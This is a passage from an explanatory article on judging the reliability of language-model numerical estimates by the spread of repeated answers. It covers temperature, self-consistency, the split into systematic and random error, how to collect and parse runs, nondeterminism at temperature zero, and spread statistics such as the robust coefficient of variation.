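# Using the spread of repeated answers to judge the reliability of numerical estimates from language models

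## What repeated estimates can reveal about error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to estimate quantities such as the protein in a food, the solubility of a molecule, or the number of piano tuners in a city. When a user asks the same question several times, the model's answers often differ. Their spread, or how far apart they are, is easy to measure without access to the inside of the model. Researchers use it to decide which estimates to accept and which to check.

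Suppose a user asks a model how many grams of protein are in 100 grams of a food, and does so in five separate conversations so that no answer can influence another. For almonds, the model answers 21, 21, 21, 21 and 22. For a regional fish stew, it answers 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20. (These figures are invented.) Most people would trust the almond estimate more, even without knowing the true value for either food.

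In practice, a model's numerical estimates can vary widely when the same request is repeated. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* tested four leading models by repeatedly asking them for the carbohydrate content of meals in 13 phone photographs. The differences between answers to identical requests were large enough to cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar in someone who used the estimates to dose insulin.

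### Why one question yields several numbers

A model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text about four characters long. To choose the next token it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

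If the next token is the first digit of an estimate, a model at $T=1$ might give the digits 1, 2 and 9 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes output at this setting as mostly, though not completely, deterministic. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) had four models estimate the coefficients of causal equations, and the larger models' estimates still varied substantially over 25 runs at temperature zero, possibly because of the provider's hardware or software.

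Users of many recent models cannot set the temperature. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to reject requests that contain it. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of errors on Claude Haiku 5.5 too. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which gpt-5-nano accepts only the default of 1. Repeated runs on such models show whatever randomness the provider has built in.

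A single randomly chosen token can greatly affect the answer, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and one early token can change the reasoning that follows. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cyclist who makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B model took the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. Two randomly sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

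Repeated answers can diverge in more places on an estimate than on a word problem, because the model has to supply the inputs as well as the steps. An order-of-magnitude question is usually answered by breaking the quantity into factors, such as a population times a rate times a fraction. Two chains of reasoning may use different factors, or the same factors with different values, and three factors that are each 30 percent too high multiply to a result 2.2 times the correct value. Slips in the powers of ten cause larger errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt with a warning that a dropped or extra factor of ten is the most common failure, and an instruction to leave the multiplication to a calculator.

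### From voting to spread

The idea of judging reliability from repeated answers goes back to "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models". Standard practice at the time was to have the model write one chain of reasoning, always choosing the most likely token, and to accept the result. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each answer by the probability the model had assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, gave no further improvement (74.1 percent), because the probabilities barely differed between chains.

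Wang and colleagues also found that, on GSM8K, the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer correlated highly with accuracy. They suggested that low agreement could therefore serve as a sign of low confidence without requiring labelled data or extra training. Later work on numerical estimates builds on this correlation.

Voting works when wrong answers are scattered enough that none is as common as the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly 30 percent of the time, so that about 12 of 40 reasoning chains end in the correct answer. If the other 28 scatter over ten values, with no more than five votes for any of them, the correct answer still wins. But if 15 of the 28 share one wrong value, the correct answer loses, and further sampling makes that loss more certain. The guide's claim that accuracy always improves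 with more samples is too strong, because a vote over many runs converges on the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for such cases, where a larger vote lowers accuracy.

Voting also needs answers that either match or do not, a condition that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states explicitly. The five stew estimates all differ, so each gets one vote, even though 9 and 11 are close while 6 and 20 are far apart. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but thought it could extend to other questions if a good measure of consistency between outputs could be defined. The distance between two numbers is such a measure. For an open-ended quantity, a central value therefore replaces the winning answer, and a measure of spread replaces the share of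 votes.

The median is usually a better central value than the mean. *OmniPred* (2024) trained a language model to predict numerical results. On a set of machine-learning tasks, the median of the model's sampled answers had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the mean. The paper attributes the difference to occasional extreme outliers, typically caused by a wrong exponent or leading digit, any one of which can shift the mean substantially. On easier tasks, where the model had almost no error, the median and mean did equally well. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) also take the median of repeated nutrient estimates, and pair it with a measure of spread that a few extreme answers cannot dominate.

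### Systematic and random error

What repetition can and cannot remove follows from a short calculation. Let $\theta$ be the reference value, meaning the measured or researched value against which someone scores the estimate. Let $X$ be the answer from one run, $\mu$ the average of the answers over endlessly many runs, and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The error of one run splits into two parts:

$$X - \theta = (X - \mu) + (\mu - \theta)$$

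The first part is random error, which changes from run to run. The second is systematic error, the same in every run. Squaring both sides and taking the expectation produces a cross term, $2(\mu-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[X-\mu]$, which is zero because $X$ averages to $\mu$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-\theta)^2\right] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Now average $k$ independent runs. The average still centres on $\mu$, so the systematic error is unchanged. The sum of $k$ runs has variance $k\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, so

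$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{X}_k-\theta)^2\right] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

If the five answers for the stew are the model's whole distribution, each equally likely, the mean is 12 grams and the variance is 22.8. If a laboratory measures 9 grams, the squared systematic error is $3^2 = 9$ and the expected squared error of one run is 31.8. Averaging five runs reduces the expected squared error to $9 + 4.56 = 13.56$, and averaging twenty reduces it to 10.14, but no number of runs brings it below 9. The median also stays too high, settling over many runs at 11 grams, 2 grams above the measured value.

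In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of decomposition to language models. They note that statisticians usually take the expectation over many retrained versions of a model, whereas here the model stays fixed and the expectation is over the randomness of its output. Izzard and colleagues caution that repeated answers share their errors because they come from the same parameters and training data. With a fixed model, this caution applies to the systematic error, which is the distance between the truth and the mean of the model's answer distribution. Random errors still cancel when answers are averaged, because runs in fresh contexts are independent draws from that distribution.

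In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) give two examples of the trade-off between bias and variance. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The correct year is 1992. The answers were 1986 ± 0 at temperature zero and 1991.7 ± 8.4 at the default temperature. The temperature-zero answer has a squared error of 36 however often the question is repeated. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a single answer at the default temperature has a larger expected squared error, about 70.7, but averaging two answers reduces it to 35.4 and averaging ten reduces it to 7.1. The other question asked when Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), and the answers were 1870 ± 0 at temperature zero and 1875 ± 5 at temperature 1. In this case, even a single answer at temperature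 1 has a smaller expected squared error than the temperature-zero answer, 34 against 64. Two questions do not establish a rule about temperature, but they show that forcing the spread to zero can leave the estimate further from the truth.

### The assumption that spread tracks error

Five answers give an estimate of $\sigma$ but no information about $\mu - \theta$, because calculating that difference requires $\theta$, which the answers don't provide. Anyone who ranks estimates by spread therefore uses only one of the two terms and assumes that the total error follows the same order. This assumption is justified only if items with more scattered answers also tend to have larger total errors.

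Judging reliability by the spread of repeated answers can fail. In a third invented example, the maker of a protein bar has changed the recipe, and the bar now contains 9 grams of protein per 100 grams, but most of the text in the model's training data still gives the old figure of 15.

| Food | Five answers | Reference value | Squared systematic error | Variance | Expected squared error, one run | Expected squared error, average of five |
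|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 21, 21, 21, 21, 22 | 21 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Fish stew | 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 | 9 | 9.00 | 22.80 | 31.80 | 13.56 |
| Protein bar | 15, 15, 15, 15, 16 | 9 | 38.44 | 0.16 | 38.60 | 38.47 |

Spread puts the almonds and the bar level, as the two safe estimates, yet the bar has the largest error of the three.

Spread and error are linked partly because variance is a component of a single answer's error. Even if systematic error were unrelated to spread, single answers would be further off on average for questions whose answers vary more. Averaging $k$ runs weakens this link by reducing the variance's contribution to $\sigma^2/k$. For an estimate that already combines many runs, spread is therefore a useful warning only if systematic error is also larger on questions whose answers vary more.

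There is a decent reason to expect that. When a fact appears often and consistently in the training text, the model puts most of its probability on one value. When the text contains little about it, many values remain plausible, so the draws vary, and their centre may be little better than a guess. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) offers some direct evidence from predictions of solubility in water. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned three identical predictions for 38 percent of the molecules whose values it could recall, and for 18 percent of those it never recalled. The difference is in the expected direction, but 18 percent is a high rate of complete agreement for values the model never recalled. The Kreeda Bharti question also fits, since Gemini answered it correctly and with high confidence in Hindi, the language of the source article, but gave scattered answers in other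 languages.

Repeated answers can cluster as tightly around a false value as around a true one, and reasoning may make this more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its weights. Each version answered every question in five benchmarks eight times. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions the model got wrong, which could have distorted the comparison, but the effect remained when only questions that both modes got wrong were compared, in all nine cases with enough such questions.

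These benchmarks have exact answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to estimates of protein or solubility. Results also differ between studies. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason, the larger the share of their error that comes from variance. They compared long reasoning with short, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with none, so both findings can hold. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also criticizes the measure Hägele and colleagues used for categorical answers. When a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts all of the error on that question as variance, however rarely the model deviates. Whether spread tracks error therefore needs to be tested on each kind of question, using reference values.

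### Improving an estimate and flagging a doubtful one

Repeated estimates can be used for aggregating or flagging. Aggregating combines the runs into one better number. It reduces the variance term even if spread and systematic error are unrelated, but it does not remove the systematic error. Flagging leaves the number unchanged and uses the spread to decide whether someone should check it. This can catch a large systematic error, but only if the runs also vary widely.

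A sign of confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be useless for weighting votes. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by such signs, on eight models and five benchmarks. Some of the signs separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but weighting did not beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations once Althoubi had corrected for the number of tests. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain vote, and when it picked a different one, it was right 56.3 percent of the time.

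Aggregating repeated answers can still leave a large error. In the nutrition data, the medians of repeated answers for 30 ingredients with reference values had a median error of 31.9 percent for nutrient ratios. Izzard and colleagues reduced this to 10.1 percent by adding checks from outside the repeated answers. For example, they required the parts of a nutrient to add up to its total, and they searched the web when a record failed. Their procedure flags values with a wide spread as doubtful and passes those with a narrow spread to the next check.

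## Collecting repeated estimates

The method of collecting repeated answers affects how much they vary. A vague question or a faulty parser creates spread unrelated to the model's uncertainty, and some settings suppress spread that would reflect it.

### Asking the question and recording the answers

The question should specify the quantity, the unit and the form of the answer. "How much protein is in this fish stew?" could mean per 100 grams or per bowl. If the model answers per 100 grams in three runs and per bowl in two, the answers might be 9, 10, 11, 30 and 33, with most of the spread caused by the ambiguous question. Asking for "grams of protein per 100 grams of cooked stew, as a single number" avoids this.

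A precise definition does not help if the model has to do arithmetic it is bad at. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score transcripts of earnings calls on thirteen measures. One was the share of words that are specific, such as names, dates and sums of money. The prompt spelled out the categories, yet the models agreed less on this measure than on any other. Much of the disagreement came from the total word count, which the models put at anywhere from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Substituting the true count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. It is safer to ask only for the quantities that the model has to supply and to compute the rest in code.

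Default values can create false agreement. The prompt for political risk set 0.00 as the value for any transcript with no explicit reference to it. Anthropic's and Alibaba's models returned exactly 0.00 for more than 99 percent of the transcripts, while the other five returned nonzero values for 12 to 42 percent. Repeated runs that fall back on a default would have no spread and would therefore look very reliable. Allowing a reply such as "cannot estimate" separates these cases from real zeros.

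Each request should go in a new conversation that contains only the question, so that the runs stay independent. Other questions in the same prompt can also affect the answer. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, had seven models with public weights rate "a human" and "an AI system" on eight attributes, using a scale from 1 to 7. When both appeared in one prompt along with a dog, a calculator and two other things to rate, the difference between the human and AI ratings on moral judgment moved 2.6 points in the human's favour, compared with separate prompts. Someone with 50 foods to estimate should therefore send 50 separate questions instead of one list.

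*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which sent each model the same request 200 times, contains a good template for recording how answers were collected. The record gives the date and time of the calls, the model identifier in the request, the identifier the service returned, the service's address and any extra parameters. If a provider does not disclose a default setting, the record lists it as unknown. It also notes that one model, Sonar, searches for information by default, so its answers could vary because the search results vary.

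The exact identifier matters because providers withdraw models, and nobody outside the provider can repeat a test on a closed model after that. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. The service that Tian used withdrew all seven models within ten weeks of the data collection. Because the weights were public, Tian downloaded the same models and repeated the test three months later. The average differences on the eight attributes correlated at 0.98 with the original ones.

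It also helps to save the full text of every answer and log its length. Tian's first manuscript gave the maximum answer length as 40 tokens, but the log later showed that it had been 12.

A program then has to extract a number from each answer. When an answer contained no digits, Tian's first parser took the first number word, so it read a refusal containing the Chinese *yí gè* ("a", literally "one unit") as a rating of 1. A stricter parser accepted a number only if it was the whole answer, came at the start or end, or appeared in a phrase such as "I would rate it a 5". Tian checked this parser by hand on 226 answers, most of them difficult cases. It matched the human reading for 93.4 percent of them, which corresponds to a match rate of about 99 percent across all answers. One of the answers it misread began with a 7 and then gave the rating as 100.

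A parsing error in an open-ended quantity can be any size, whereas a misread rating on a seven-point scale is wrong by at most six points. For example, a parser that stops at the comma reads "1,200" as 1. In a set of five answers, one such mistake can account for most of the spread, so extreme values need checking against the saved text.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Answers without a usable number should be counted separately, with a reason recorded for each. In Tian's audit, 932 of 6,784 answers (13.7 percent) had no usable rating, with rates ranging from 0.1 percent for one Llama model to 48.8 percent for Mixtral. Judging by the text, 408 broke off mid-sentence, 395 were refusals, 70 were hedges, 41 were malformed and 18 gave a number outside the scale. But 98 percent of the 932 ended exactly at the 12-token limit, and many were leading up to a rating when they were cut off. One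 read, "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional". Tian first described the failures as mostly genuine refusals, but later withdrew that description.

Length limits cause particular trouble with reasoning models, because the reasoning can use up the limit before the answer begins. All 1,024 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were empty under the same limit, and Tian later collected its ratings again with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Boustanifar and Mansouri lost only 98 of 177,086 scores, 68 because the answer hit the length limit and 30 because the answer fell into a repetitive loop.

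Dropping the failures can bias the result, because they may be more common for some questions than for others. In English, Google's Gemma-2-2B gave no usable rating in 27 percent of its answers about the human and 9 percent of those about the AI system. Tian tested how much this could matter by replacing the missing ratings with extreme values. With 1s for the AI system and 7s for the human, the AI system lost its lead on productivity. The human still led on creativity with these values and with the reverse.

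Failed requests also affect how to interpret the spread. If a model refuses six requests out of ten and gives the same number in the other four, the spread is zero, but few people would call the estimate reliable. The share of failed requests is a separate warning sign and should be reported with the spread. Anyone who repeats failed requests until they get a number should also record the failed attempts.

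### What to vary between requests

Sending the same request again measures only the randomness of the model's output, so measuring how much the answer depends on one part of the request requires changing that part.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the differences measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wording, evidence, model | Randomness in the output |
| Wording or language | Evidence, model | Dependence on the phrasing |
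| Evidence, such as a new photograph of the same meal | Wording, model | Dependence on details that leave the true value unchanged |
| Model | Wording, evidence | Dependence on one model's training |

Randomness affects the answers in all four rows, so each version of the request needs several runs to separate randomness from the effect of a new wording or photograph.

Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, made this separation for photographs of food. They collected 20 pairs of images at the University of Tokyo, each showing the same meal twice. The two images differed in camera viewpoint in ten pairs and in the arrangement of the dishes in the other ten. They sent each image to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in 60 independent requests per model, using the same prompt each time to ask for the meal's energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat,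 fibre and salt.

Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be single estimates from images A and B, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages over endlessly many runs. The difference between the two estimates is $D = Y_A - Y_B$, and its expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B)$$

The derivation follows the same steps as the split into systematic and random error. The two variances add because the requests are independent. The squared difference between the averages is the variability between images, and the sum of the variances is the variability within images. Wang, Lane and Waki took the square root of each part to return to the original units, then divided by the meal's average estimate to compare nutrients.

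In an invented example, the carbohydrate estimates for image A average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 6, and those for image B average 72 grams with a standard deviation of 8. The between-image part is $12^2 = 144$, the within-image part is $36 + 64 = 100$, and the total is 244. Their square roots are 12, 10 and 15.6 grams, or 18, 15 and 24 percent of the average estimate of 66 grams. Someone who repeated the request with image A alone would see a standard deviation of 6 grams and miss the 12-gram gap between the two averages.

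That gap also gives information about systematic error that repeated runs on a single image cannot provide. Both images show the same meal, so there is only one true value. If the averages are 12 grams apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 6 grams or more.

For both models, energy estimates varied least relative to their size, and carbohydrate and protein estimates varied less than those for most other nutrients. Estimates of salt and fibre, which are hard to see in a photograph, varied a lot even when the image stayed the same. Wang, Lane and Waki suggest that the model has to guess these from prior knowledge. GPT-5.1 varied more overall than the older GPT-4o, mainly because its estimates differed more between images of the same meal. Its estimates changed about equally with a new viewpoint and a new arrangement, whereas GPT-4o's changed more with a new arrangement. Within a single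 image, the two models varied by similar amounts, so they would have seemed about equally stable in a test that only repeated the request.

The study had no reference values, so it cannot show whether the nutrients with the widest spread also had the largest errors, or which image in a pair led to the better estimate.

Tian's audit tested four wordings in English and four in Chinese. Each model answered every prompt eight times, or five times in one case, at a temperature of 0.7. For the median model, all usable answers were identical on 71 percent of prompts. Tian calculated the gap between the ratings of the human and the AI system for each model and attribute, once from the even-numbered runs and once from the odd-numbered runs. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.98. But gaps from different wordings correlated at only 0.53 on average, and those from the English and Chinese prompts at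 0.56. On moral judgment, the average gap ranged from 0.75 points in the human's favour with one wording to 0.91 points in the AI system's favour with another.

Wording may affect estimates of physical quantities less than it affects ratings. A rating has no true value, and a new wording can change the question slightly. For example, the Chinese prompts used a word closer to "efficient" where the English ones used "productive". The protein content of a food is the same however someone asks for it. Even so, the audit shows that a model can give very consistent answers to each of two wordings, but a different answer for each.

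The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. Boustanifar and Mansouri sent 1,946 transcripts from 2024 to one inexpensive model from each of seven providers, with identical prompts and the temperature at zero. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. For each measure, they described the score that model $m$ gave to call $i$ as

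$$\text{Score}_{im} = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_m + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the part of call $i$'s score that all the models share, $\gamma_m$ is model $m$'s general tendency to score high or low, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is the remainder. On average, $\alpha_i$, $\gamma_m$ and $\varepsilon_{im}$ accounted for 34, 33 and 32 percent of the variance. Each model scored each call only once per measure, so the remainder includes both a model's particular response to a transcript and variation between runs.

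At least some of the remainder seems to come from real differences in how the models read the calls. Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs in their November 2024 call. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk, citing this discussion. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs, but classed them as not a significant political risk and scored the call 0.00.

The average of the seven models' scores was more reliable for ranking calls (mean reliability 0.84, where 1 is perfect) than for measuring their absolute levels (0.72). A model that scores every call too high shifts the absolute level without changing the ranking, and an estimate in grams depends on the absolute level.

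Because the seven models included some old ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, Boustanifar and Mansouri scored 250 of the calls again with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The newer models agreed more, but their scores were still not interchangeable. The correlation between the two providers rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment.

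Repeating one prompt on one model keeps the wording, the evidence and the model constant, so any error they introduce is systematic and does not show in the spread. Varying the request makes part of it visible. With 20 requests, for example, someone could send four wordings five times each, label every answer with its wording, and apply the Tokyo formula to each pair of wordings. With only five runs per wording, chance adds an average of $\mathrm{Var}(Y_A)/5 + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B)/5$ to the squared difference between the two averages, which should be subtracted. Using a second model can also reveal some errors that the first one repeats every time.

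### Choosing a temperature

Temperature determines how much of a model's uncertainty appears in the spread. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible first digits when it is uncertain, and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 when it is confident. The table shows how often two runs would begin with different digits.

| Temperature | Uncertain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
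| 0.2 | 6% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 54% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 29% |
| 5 | 66% | 59% |

At a temperature of 0.2, five runs on the uncertain question would all begin with the same digit 86 percent of the time, and would then look like five runs on the confident question. At 5, answers to both questions vary so much that the spread barely distinguishes them. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and in this example it separates the two questions best.

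A low temperature can hide a model's uncertainty. For example, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti were identical at temperature zero but scattered at the default setting.

Two models with the same temperature can still differ in how much randomness their settings allow, because many systems also apply a limit called top-p. This limit restricts the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to $p$. When Tian repeated the audit, the temperature was 0.7 for every model, but the software applied a top-p of 0.9 to the Llama models, 0.8 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and no limit to most of the others. A smaller spread from the Qwen model could therefore partly reflect its stricter limit.

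Services that restrict the temperature have different rules. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the model's temperature must be 1 or left unset. According to a reply in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 allows the setting when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, silently ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5. The request still succeeds, so a user who asked for zero could easily record a setting that never took effect.

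Spread can still be measured when a model's temperature is fixed at 1, which is a sensible setting for the purpose. Answers do vary under fixed settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5, at its fixed temperature, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The number of valid cases was the same in all three runs for 33 requirements and varied for the other 10.

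### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Answers still vary at temperature zero because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

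A model's token scores come from a very large number of such additions. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The scores for an identical prompt therefore shift slightly as traffic changes. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the shifts come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

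Hardware and number formats also affect a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may send successive requests to different GPUs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du (2026) got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats.

These shifts change the text only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, as both Du and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explain. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, and the two texts diverged from there. The effects can be large when a model writes long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics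 with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit format.

Hosted services show the same instability. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature zero. On college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and it never produced the same full text all ten times. When the team ran a small Llama model on its own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, the results were identical across runs.

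This variation is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling because it shows near-ties between the two leading tokens but little about the rest of the distribution. If the first digit of an estimate has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rounding will rarely change which digit ranks first, so nearly every run will begin with the same digit even though the others have a combined probability of 40 percent. The amount of variation also depends on traffic and hardware, which are unrelated to the question. Runs sent at the same moment may share those conditions, so they may not be independent.

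Brief answers vary even less. Atil and colleagues found that outputs became less stable as they grew longer, and a one-number reply has only a few tokens where a near-tie could occur.

The variation still carries some information. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical effects hardly change probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain. This may be why salt and fibre estimates fluctuated so much in the Tokyo study, which used settings meant to be deterministic. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced a wider spread of estimates for each image.

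Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a non-zero temperature for anyone with enough computing power. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, runs each model on its grammar task once at temperature zero and three times at the model's default temperature.

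## Measuring the spread

A program can sort estimates for 50 foods from most to least consistent if the spread of each food's repeated answers is expressed as a number. Several statistics can supply that number, but the same five answers can rank as the least consistent in the set by one statistic and fairly consistent by another.

### From standard deviation to confidence score

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean. For $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

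$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

A sample of $k$ answers lies closer to its own mean than to the mean of the model's full distribution. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $k-1$ instead of $k$ corrects for this. The stew example divided by 5 and got a variance of 22.8 because it treated the five answers as the whole distribution. Treated as a sample, they have a variance of 28.5 and a standard deviation of 5.3 grams.

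The range is the largest answer minus the smallest. It is easy to explain, but it depends only on the two most extreme answers. It also grows with the number of runs. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.7 with twenty, so ranges are comparable only between items with the same number of runs.

Both statistics have the units of the quantity, so they cannot show whether a model is more consistent about protein in grams or energy in kilocalories. The coefficient of variation (CV), $s/|\bar{x}|$, removes the units by dividing the standard deviation by the absolute value of the mean.

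A single extreme answer can dominate all three. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is more resistant. To calculate it, take the median $\tilde{x}$ of the answers, find each answer's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The robust CV is then

$$\mathrm{CV}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}{|\tilde{x}|}$$

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by $1/0.6745 = 1.4826$ therefore puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. The scaled MAD is still useful when the answers are not normally distributed, since the constant only changes the scale.

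Izzard and colleagues convert the robust CV into a confidence score:

$$C = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CV}_{\text{robust}}}$$

The score is 1 when the robust CV is 0, and 0.5 when the robust CV is 1. It sorts items in the reverse order of the robust CV, so it adds no information. It is also not a probability, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the estimate has a 95 percent chance of being right.

### What a robust measure hides

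Izzard and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model that gives the protein in 100 grams of chicken breast as 31, 29, 32, 30 and 280 grams. The mean is 80.4, far from all five answers. The standard deviation is 111.6, which gives a CV of 1.39. The median is 31. The answers differ from it by 0, 2, 1, 1 and 249, so the MAD is 1. The robust CV is $1.4826/31 = 0.048$ and the score is 0.95.

| Food | Answers (g) | Standard deviation | Range | CV | MAD | Robust CV | Score |
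|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 21, 21, 21, 21, 22 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fish stew | 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 | 5.3 | 14 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Chicken breast | 31, 29, 32, 30, 280 | 111.6 | 251 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The chicken estimate is the least reliable of the three by the CV, but much more reliable than the stew estimate by the robust CV. The robust CV is the right measure for judging the median, because the median of 31 grams is a sensible estimate and would not change if the fifth answer were 28,000.

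But the score of 0.95 also does not reflect that one answer in five was wrong by a factor of nine. Someone who sees the high score and later asks the model only once could easily get such an answer. The median can also be wrong. If each run has a one-in-five chance of this mistake, three or more of five runs will make it about 6 percent of the time. The answers might then be 30, 31, 280, 290 and 300, with a median of 280, a robust CV of 0.106 and a score of 0.90.

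Both versions of the CV are therefore worth calculating. When the ordinary CV is many times larger than the other, a few stray answers are usually the cause, and their saved text may show a parsing error or a lost decimal point.

An outlying answer can also be the most accurate one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web to estimate the probability of an event. In five independent trials, the system forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. The mean forecast was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20. One trial gave 0.28 because only in that trial did the system conclude that the site used static map images that would take years to update. The name did not appear by the deadline. A median would have given little weight to the 0.28 forecast, even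 though it was the only one based on the decisive fact.

### Relative and absolute spread

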